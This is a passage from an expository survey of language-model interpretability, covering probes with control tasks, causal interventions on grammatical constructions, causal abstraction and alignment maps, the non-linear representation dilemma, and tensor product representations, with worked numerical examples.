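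An activation usually contains enough information to identify its word, so a powerful probe with enough labelled examples could learn almost any task from scratch. To guard against this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a second probe trained on random labels. For part-of-speech probes, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept in every sentence. For dependency probes, they randomly chose whether each word would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Grammar doesn't help with these control tasks, so a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

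They compared simple probes with neural networks that have one hidden layer of 1,000 units, all reading ELMo's first layer:

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

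Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises its accuracy on real part-of-speech labels by 0.1 points and its accuracy on random labels by 21.6. The probe with a hidden layer is also slightly more accurate at predicting random links between words than grammatical ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one) to 16.6 for parts of speech, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels.

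Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer's advantage in accuracy comes from making words easier to recognise.

Critics doubted that random labels make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is always a noun or always a verb in a control task, whereas real tagging depends on context. A probe that only memorises is therefore ideal for the control task, which makes the task a poor imitation of a linguistic one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a learned prompt to get the labels from the language model itself. This method scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make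 it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels has to come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing selectivity with a measure of how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which also penalises complex probes.

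This dispute matters most for powerful probes. The structural probe is a single matrix, and it did far worse on a random layer than on trained ones. This is fairly good evidence that training gave BERT something close to linguists' syntax trees, but it doesn't show that BERT uses them.

Manning later helped test whether models do better on grammar when probes recover more accurate syntax trees from their activations. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compares the accuracy of three syntax probes on 32 models with the models' scores on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Probe accuracy didn't clearly predict these scores, on the whole benchmark or on particular grammatical phenomena. Models may not rely on the trees, or getting the grammar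 right may depend on so much else that small differences between trees hardly matter.

### Moving a gap between constructions

Interventions test more directly whether a model uses grammatical information. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applies them to sentences in which a phrase has moved from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked". "Who" is called the filler, and the empty place after the verb is called the gap. The sentence can end after "liked", whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him".

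Boguraev and colleagues studied seven constructions of this kind, including questions ("Who did the man like?"), relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). Linguistic theories largely agree that these constructions share an underlying structure, though they look quite different. If a model has learned that structure, information about a filler in one construction should have the same effect when researchers insert it into another.

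For each pair of sentences, the researchers take an activation $b$ from the sentence without a filler and the corresponding activation $s$ from the sentence with one. They then replace $b$ with

$$b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a,$$

where $a$ is a direction of length 1. With $a$ = (0, 1, 0), $b$ = (2, −1, 3) and $s$ = (5, 1, 0), the result is (2, 1, 3). Only the part of the activation along $a$ comes from the other sentence. If $a$ carries the information that there is a filler, the model should now end the sentence instead of adding "him".

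Training adjusts $a$ so that the swap changes the prediction in the intended way, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers repeated this at every layer and at each word position from the filler onwards, in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 200 training sentences and their counterparts for each construction.

Changing the prediction in the construction used for training shows little, since the researchers optimised $a$ to do that, so they also trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. Two controls helped to rule out simpler explanations. One was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, as in "the man liked" and "the man ran". This second control requires the same choice between "him" and a full stop, so a direction that merely meant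 "end the sentence here" should have worked on it too.

The directions affected the held-out constructions significantly more than either control, at every word position in the one-clause sentences. A similar pattern appeared in all three model sizes. This is much better evidence of a shared grammatical structure than a successful probe would be.

The sharing was far from perfect, though. Transfer was stronger when both sentences involved people ("who") or both involved things ("what"), even within one construction, although this difference plays no role in the usual account of these sentences. Rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions. Directions learned on common constructions also tended to transfer better, but this trend was weaker. Relative clauses were an exception, since they were the most frequent construction but directions learned on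 them transferred poorly. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to relative clauses sharing few grammatical properties with the rarer constructions. That is plausible, since similar constructions did transfer better overall, but seven constructions is a small sample for testing it.

Directions learned on one-clause sentences also worked less well on longer ones, such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked". They worked on the first few words, before the model can distinguish the two types. They lost much of their effect at "said" and partly recovered by "liked". If the models had a single modular mechanism for gaps, it should work throughout the sentence.

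The researchers chose the family of constructions, wrote the sentence templates, and decided that the swap would use a single direction, but the pattern of transfer came from the models. The researchers tested only English sentences made from templates.

### Features shared across languages

Linguists use terms such as "plural" and "past tense" for languages that mark them very differently. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looked for internal states that likewise represent the same grammatical concept across languages. It studied two models with 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya 23, which was designed for 23 languages.

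The search combined unlabelled and labelled data:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's middle layer, without any grammatical labels.
2. Using annotated sentences, they trained a linear probe for each concept in each language, such as gender in French.
3. They estimated how much each autoencoder feature influenced each probe's verdict, and kept the 32 most influential.
4. They compared the resulting lists across languages.

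The lists overlapped by up to 50%, counting shared features as a fraction of all the features on either list. At 50%, two lists of 32 have about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Sharing is more surprising for gender than for number, because "more than one" means much the same in every language, while the same noun is often masculine in one language and feminine in another.

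Removing every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. So the probes relied mostly on a small group of very general features, but these tests don't show whether the model relies on them too.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model itself by having it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one feature to a multiple of its highest observed value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation as intended, and rarely changed another grammatical property. For some concepts, one feature often wasn't enough. The researchers had to tune the strength to the concept and language, and large values sometimes produced gibberish. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little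 effect on the translations.

The annotated sentences determined which features the researchers looked at, although nobody specified the features in advance, and the researchers picked the ones for the translation test by hand. The autoencoders were trained mainly on English text, so their features may suit English better than other languages. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that models probably divide up grammar differently from people, so someone relying on a label such as "plural" could wrongly predict when a feature will be active.

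### The balance of 337 studies

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in transformers, which appeared up to July 2025 and contain 3,074 separate results. It concludes that the models have learned a lot of grammar. Probes recovered the syntactic information they targeted in 85% of the 147 studies that used them. Of the 140 studies that examined internal components or processes, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

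Models averaged 72% on BLiMP, where guessing would get 50%, but their scores varied by phenomenon. The median score was above 85% in every agreement category. It was below 75% for quantifiers such as "every", for words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context, and for the rules on which noun a pronoun can refer to and where a gap can occur. Graichen and colleagues see a divide between formal grammar, which models handle well, and phenomena that also involve meaning. The best models did much better than these medians, though, and matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories.

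Results from outside the benchmarks, covering 113 languages, partly support this divide. Accuracy was above average for parts of speech and agreement, and below average for negation and for which objects a verb can take. But it was also below average for hierarchical structure, which is among the most formal parts of grammar. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of a language's digital resources.

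Probes, however, recover information about almost every phenomenon at similar rates, including phenomena that models handle badly. This fits the finding that a model's probe accuracy doesn't predict its BLiMP score, and makes the figure of 85% less impressive than it looks. Researchers seem to have noticed the problem, since the number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique.

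Only 19% of the studies used interventions. English was the only language in 69% of them, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. Journals and conferences also tend to favour positive findings. The review therefore provides strong evidence that small transformers from a few years ago encoded a good deal of English grammar, but much weaker evidence about how any model uses it.

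### A search for abstraction that failed

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to learn how models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They used two standard methods and concluded that neither could answer the question.

One approach was to treat a large share of attention from "Labradoodle" to "dog" as a sign that the model relates the two words. This assumes that the activation at a word's position still represents that word in later layers. But by the middle layers, the activations were much less similar to the vectors they started from, because attention mixes in information from other positions. Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the word vectors and added noise to the attention computation, and the pictures of attention still looked linguistically meaningful, so a plausible picture is poor evidence that the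 model relates the words.

That is a strong objection to interpreting attention by eye, but the claim about lost words is too strong. An activation can change a lot from its starting value and still carry information about its word. The structural probe recovered links between particular words from BERT's fifteenth layer, which would be hard to explain if the positions no longer corresponded to words. Attention can also be tested more strictly than by eye. Coenen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the attention between pairs of words, and it predicted whether new pairs had a dependency link with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

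The other method used BERT's word vectors to predict the properties that people list for things. In one collection of 541 words and 2,526 properties, the predictions scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close to the method's maximum, since predicting the table of properties from itself scored only 0.27. But when the researchers replaced the words' true categories with random ones, for example treating a dog as a kind of tool, the score fell only to 0.23. The method therefore couldn't show whether the vectors contain the categories, which were the abstraction the researchers were looking for.

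They also report that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones, but their figures don't support this. The score with shuffled properties was 0.10, so the vectors seem to contain some information about what words mean. The experiments don't test grammar, but studies of grammar could also corrupt the one thing the method should detect and see whether the score drops.

### The linguist's categories or an approximation

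Linguists don't agree on a single set of grammatical categories to look for in models. Some treat the preposition in "near trees" as the head of the phrase, and others the noun. Hewitt and Manning chose to probe for distances partly because the activations can then differ from such decisions and still match most of the tree. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) scores the probe's trees against two rival annotation schemes. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits the probe to dependency trees and then uses the probe's distances to test an account from a different school of grammar. A good fit to one scheme doesn't show that a model uses that scheme rather than a similar one.

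In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that the exact description of a network is numerical, and that symbols and rules only approximate it, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. On this account, an imperfect fit between symbolic rules and a network is unsurprising. The rules can explain most of what a system does, but where they fail, the explanation has to come from the numerical description.

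Several of the results fit this view. In an exact tree, every link would have a squared length of 1, but Coenen and colleagues found that the average in BERT varied from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. They take this as a sign that BERT represents something quantitative that dependency grammar leaves out. The role of frequency in filler-gap sentences also fits, because a rule of grammar applies equally to common and rare constructions, while training adjusts a network's weights more often for the common ones.

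The methods could also cause the deviations. If a single direction captures only part of the mechanism for gaps, transfer would be incomplete even if the model followed an exact rule. Boguraev and colleagues also consider that the categories may be fuzzy in people too. In that case, a model that departs from the textbook rule might describe human language better than the rule does.

Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that interventions and carefully controlled training data could help test theories of the knowledge behind how people use language. Linguists have often dismissed language models as capturing only the use, which he says may be premature, though he calls the evidence so far tentative. A rule that plural subjects take plural verbs should work as well for "blicks" as for "dogs", so invented words are a useful test of whether a model has learned the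 rule. Graichen and colleagues note that models often do worse on agreement with rare or invented words, which suggests that what the models have learned is still partly tied to the words they learned it from.

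## Matching a network to an algorithm, and why a match can always be found

Asking whether a model follows a rule of grammar is one case of asking whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Correct answers aren't enough to tell, because different algorithms can produce the same answers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that reading the weights isn't enough either.

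Causal abstraction is a standard for when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. The algorithm qualifies if changing one of its intermediate results always has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

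Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. "Run" gives the value of every variable once the computation has finished. $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result should therefore give the same values as running the algorithm with the matching intervention.

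### Swapping one intermediate answer

Psychologists test abstract reasoning in children and chimpanzees with a task about two pairs of objects, a with b and c with d. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. For example, it is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. The obvious algorithm computes P, whether a equals b, and Q, whether c equals d, and returns "yes" if P and Q are the same.

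A small network can do this for inputs of 0 and 1. In a simplified version of one that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, the first layer has four neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c).$$

The rest of the network adds the first two values, adds the last two, and outputs the size of the difference between the sums. An output of 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no".

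In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copy part of the source's activation into the base run. To test whether the first two neurons hold P, they copy those two:

| Run | Input (a, b, c, d) | First-layer neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 (no) |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 (no) |
| Base with the source's first two neurons | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (yes) |

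The network outputs "no" for both inputs but "yes" after the swap, which matches the algorithm. For the base, P is "yes" and Q is "no". Taking P from the source changes it to "no", so P and Q now agree and the algorithm outputs "yes".

Suppose someone claims instead that the first neuron alone holds P. This claim is wrong, but it passes the test with the source in the table. It fails with 0, 1, 1, 1 as the source, because the first neuron is 0 in both runs, so copying it leaves the output at "no". Researchers therefore try many swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Guessing would score about 50% on a task with two equally common answers.

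### Variables spread over several neurons

An intermediate result needn't have neurons of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons rotate the input pair by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The network then adds the two values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive, which gives the right answer for all four possible pairs.

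To test whether the first neuron holds the first input, one can copy its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). If it does, both inputs should now count as 1, but the activation is (0.60, 0.94), which gives −0.26 and the answer "false". Undoing the rotation before the swap fixes this. The base is then (0, 1) again and the source (1, 1), so swapping the first number gives (1, 1). Applying the rotation again gives (0.60, 1.28), which results in 0.08 and the answer "true".

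*Distributed alignment search* looks for such a rotation when nobody knows it:

1. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many rotated coordinates each of the algorithm's variables gets.
2. They rotate the base and source activations, copy the coordinates for one variable from source to base, and rotate the result back.
3. They run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction.
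4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the predicted output more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The rotation is an *alignment map*, a function that pairs states of the network with the variables of a proposed algorithm. Boguraev and colleagues used the simplest version, with a single coordinate, when they moved fillers between grammatical constructions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns how many coordinates to use for each variable, and applies it to the language model Alpaca. In each version, researchers supply the algorithm, and the search tests it by finding where its variables could be and how well they fit.

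Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the equality task and found a rotation that gave the two-step algorithm an accuracy of 100%. They got another perfect score on a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in one word. The algorithm's variable in that case was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Despite the perfect score, a further test showed that the matching coordinates held separate representations of the two words and not the relation between them. The equality network's representation of "a equals b" could not be split into separate representations of a and b.

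### How to match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider what happens if it can be any function that pairs each activation with its own new list of numbers. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

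- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. This is *input-injectivity*.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
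- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy input-injectivity. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly every token in practice.

The proof turns the alignment map into a lookup table. In one layer of a network for the equality task, each possible input has its own activation. If the inputs are numbered, the map can therefore give input 5 the code (5, 5) and input 9 the code (9, 9). The first coordinate is for P and the second is spare. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so P can be looked up from the first.

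Swapping P from input 9 into input 5 gives the new code (9, 5), which doesn't belong to any real input, so the map can turn it back into any unused activation. The algorithm's prediction for this swap depends only on the two inputs. If the prediction is "yes", we map the code to an activation that makes the later layers output "yes". The third assumption guarantees that one exists, and since there are infinitely more activations than inputs, unused ones never run out. Repeating this for every pair of inputs and every layer gives a perfect match.

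The construction does not depend on how the network computes its answer. It works equally well for an algorithm with quite different intermediate steps, because the map itself contains the algorithm's answer for every swap.

Philosophers had argued about a simpler version of this problem. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, Hilary Putnam and John Searle showed around 1990 that on a naive definition, far too many physical systems count as carrying out a given computation. In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, and the theorem shows that meeting it isn't enough if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

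### Networks with random weights

A perfect map could exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They compared direct matches between variables and neurons, rotations, and nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks of various sizes.

On the equality task, rotations worked much less well in the third layer of a trained network than in the first, as earlier work had found. A nonlinear map was close to perfectly accurate in every layer, including the third, where the rotation results alone might suggest that the intermediate answers had disappeared. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

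They also studied indirect object identification, a common test for language models. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence starts with the first or second name. In Pythia models with random weights, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, a nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy. The two smallest models never learn the task, even after full training, but they could still align the algorithm with these models.

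The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these networks. But a random transformer still keeps enough information about its input for a powerful map to work out the answer. Hewitt and Liang found much the same with probes, where a hidden layer let the probe learn random labels. A similar worry applies to systems that translate activations into English, since a capable translator could supply part of the meaning itself.

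A third algorithm for the equality task uses a copy of the first object as its intermediate variable. For this algorithm, all the maps stayed near 50% accuracy. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps they tried were too small.

Training did allow simpler maps to work. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model begins to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every step, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own performance. We therefore learn little about the network from a match that requires a very complex map, but may learn a good deal from a match through a simple one.

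This leaves researchers with the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can fit the same network even when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. These algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ.

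The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still compute XOR with everything else removed. They found 85, and on average they could label a circuit's neurons with logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different versions. Together, the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

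The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

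XOR is an extreme case. It has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model handles far more varied text, which should rule out many candidate explanations. The team found some support for this when they trained networks on several logic gates at once. These networks had fewer explanations for each gate, although the decline levelled off after four gates. The circuit test is also lenient, since it checks only whether a part is sufficient by itself. The six-part account of "The princess lost her crown" passed a test of that kind and then failed an adversarial one. But nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large models, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

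Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which having several good explanations isn't a problem, because an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. The pragmatic view is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model computes P, since another explanation that fits equally well may not include P. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either. Simplicity didn't single out one candidate in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron.

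### Keeping the map linear

The most obvious response to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can't hold a lookup table, and Geiger, Harding and Icard note that later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. They know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a nonlinear representation. The circle for the days of the week needs two dimensions, but a linear map can pick out the plane that contains it.

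Rotating a network's activations doesn't always give each variable its own coordinates. Some small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence after reading it one symbol at a time, stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size. In an invented example, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A B A becomes (1.01, 0.1), and B B A becomes (0.01, 1.1). The larger coordinate identifies the first symbol. But all three positions share the same two directions, so no rotation gives the first position a coordinate of its own, and swapping a coordinate would affect every position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the first symbol separately.

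The Othello model also seemed to use a nonlinear representation until relabelling the pieces made linear probes work. A linear search can therefore fail because the variable was badly chosen. In language models, some of the evidence for nonlinear representations comes from probes. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2021 result that a nonlinear structural probe recovers syntax better than the linear one with the same number of parameters.

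Linear maps can also match a model to an algorithm it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an algorithm that gives male subjects a singular verb and female subjects a plural one, as in "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English does this. But a model represents gender somewhere and has a direction that controls the verb, and a linear map can connect the two.

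To see how, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, $g$, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the choice of verb doesn't depend on it. The second, $n$, leads to "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both subjects are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). Now use the new coordinates

$$u = g, \qquad v = n - g.$$

"Man" becomes (−1, 0) and "woman" becomes (1, −2). Copying $u$ from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 0). Converting back with $g = u$ and $n = u + v$ gives (1, 1), so the model now outputs "are". Only the map connects gender to the verb, but the swap makes gender appear to control it.

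*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. It also proves a version for rotations under stricter conditions. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation could make subject gender control the verb. Pure rotations had some effect but couldn't do this consistently.

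Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, so a false match there is harmless. The other main case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column. A published benchmark had suggested that Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, might also have a "carry" variable, but searches using rotations had failed to find it. A search using the slightly more flexible map succeeded. If the model is given 27 + 64 and its carry is replaced with the "no carry" from 18 + 11, its answer should change from 91 to 81, and swaps like this usually had the predicted effect.

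The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the map used. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, so this doesn't completely rule out that Llama uses the variable. But the researchers could use the same information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which wouldn't be expected of a real carry variable. Together, these tests make it likely that the map had created the link.

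Makelov and colleagues warned earlier that swapping activations can activate a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues replied that this needn't make the explanation wrong. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with the broader risk that interventions push a network into states it wouldn't otherwise enter. But checking for unusual states won't always expose a false match, because the altered activation may be one that the network often produces, but only for other inputs.

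*Parasite Features* suggests checking the geometry instead. The researchers move an activation to many points in the map's two dimensions and record the output at each. For the gender and carry variables, the direction that separates the inputs is perpendicular to the one that changes the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions can align. The check looks useful, but the researchers admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a network are independent.

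### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers could allow complex maps but give less credit to matches that need them. This is attractive because, in the Pythia results, simpler maps worked better as the model learned the task. One natural method is to use the same kind of map on a trained network and a random one, and count only the difference in how well they match the algorithm. Hewitt and Liang did something similar when they subtracted a probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on the real ones.

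The difference would be close to zero for the eight-layer map on Pythia and large for linear maps. But this comparison can't distinguish a false match from a true one that needs a powerful map. If a trained model had a genuine nonlinear variable, and the map that revealed it also worked on random networks, the subtraction would hide the variable.

It is also unclear how much extra accuracy would justify adding a layer to the map. Researchers debating the same question about probes proposed several measures but didn't agree on one, and Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity. They are inclined to trust linear maps on the name task because the accuracy of these maps follows the model's performance most closely, but they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned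 part of the task.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the choice by not training a map. It searches for a smaller network that keeps some of the original activations unchanged, then tests that network with interchange interventions. Each retained activation corresponds to itself, so there is no trained map that could perform the algorithm's computation. However, the result is still a network, so someone has to find out what its remaining parts represent.

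### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the broad definition anyway. On their view, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because people can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But to be a good explanation, a match should also predict what the network does in cases that weren't used to find it.

Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child uses P and Q, they should also manage arrows, provided they can tell "up" from "down". We can test a network the same way by fitting the map on some kinds of objects and checking whether it works on others without adjustment. A lookup table would fail, because it has no entries for the new objects.

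One of the experiments on Pythia comes close to this test. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Testing for generalisation thus showed that the map's perfect scores depended on having seen the names. There is also some evidence that matches can pass such a test. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 result in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices that switches to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

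The result of testing a map on new cases depends a lot on how different they are from the training cases. On the equality task, the complex map scored over 80% in random networks on inputs it hadn't been trained on, because those inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. The false gender and carry variables also worked on held-out examples. A map that links gender to verbs should work for new nouns too, since the model represents their gender in much the same way. Testing on new cases is good at catching memorised matches, but it can miss a false link between two real directions. Deleting the dimensions is a better test for such links.

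Demanding a perfect match can also be a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt a common view in philosophy that a state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can sometimes be wrong. A network might solve the equality task except for one unequal pair, which it treats as equal. An algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly, but it would imply that the network never makes a mistake about whether two things are equal. The ordinary algorithm fits slightly less well but better explains the wrong answer, because it lets us say that the network misrepresented the pair.

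An accuracy of 90% could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right for nine inputs in ten and irrelevant to the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) distinguishes these cases by grouping inputs according to whether swaps between them work as predicted, then training a classifier to predict a new input's group. On a toy logic task, repeating this on the inputs where the algorithm failed led to a better algorithm. This is a step from verifying algorithms towards discovering them, although a researcher still has to propose the first one.

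## Recovering who did what to whom from a sentence vector

If an activation is just the sum of the concepts present, then "the chef saw the actor" and "the actor saw the chef" have the same activation, because they contain the same words. Language models can tell such sentences apart, so their activations must also record which word goes with which position. Cognitive scientists call the question of how a network does this the *binding problem*.

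A model could have separate concepts for "chef as subject" and "chef as object". A sum of such concepts would record who saw whom. But with 50,000 words and 100 positions, the model would need five million of them, and nothing would connect "chef as subject" to "chef as object".

### Fillers and roles

In 1987 Paul Smolensky proposed the *tensor product representation*, a solution that needs fewer vectors. It describes a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each paired with a *role*, such as "subject". Each filler and each role has its own vector, so the same model would need only 50,100 vectors.

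To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. This gives a table of numbers, called the outer product. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

$$E = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose "chef" is (1, 2), "actor" is (3, 1), "subject" is (1, 1) and "object" is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "the chef saw the actor" becomes

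$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

"The actor saw the chef" gives a different table, with rows (3, 4) and (1, 3). Adding the two word vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

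Recovering the word that fills a role is called unbinding. It uses a vector $u$ whose dot product is 1 with the chosen role and 0 with every other role. For "subject", $u$ is (1, 0), and multiplying the first table by it gives (1, 2), the vector for "chef". For "object", $u$ is (−1, 1), and the product is (3, 1), the vector for "actor". Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

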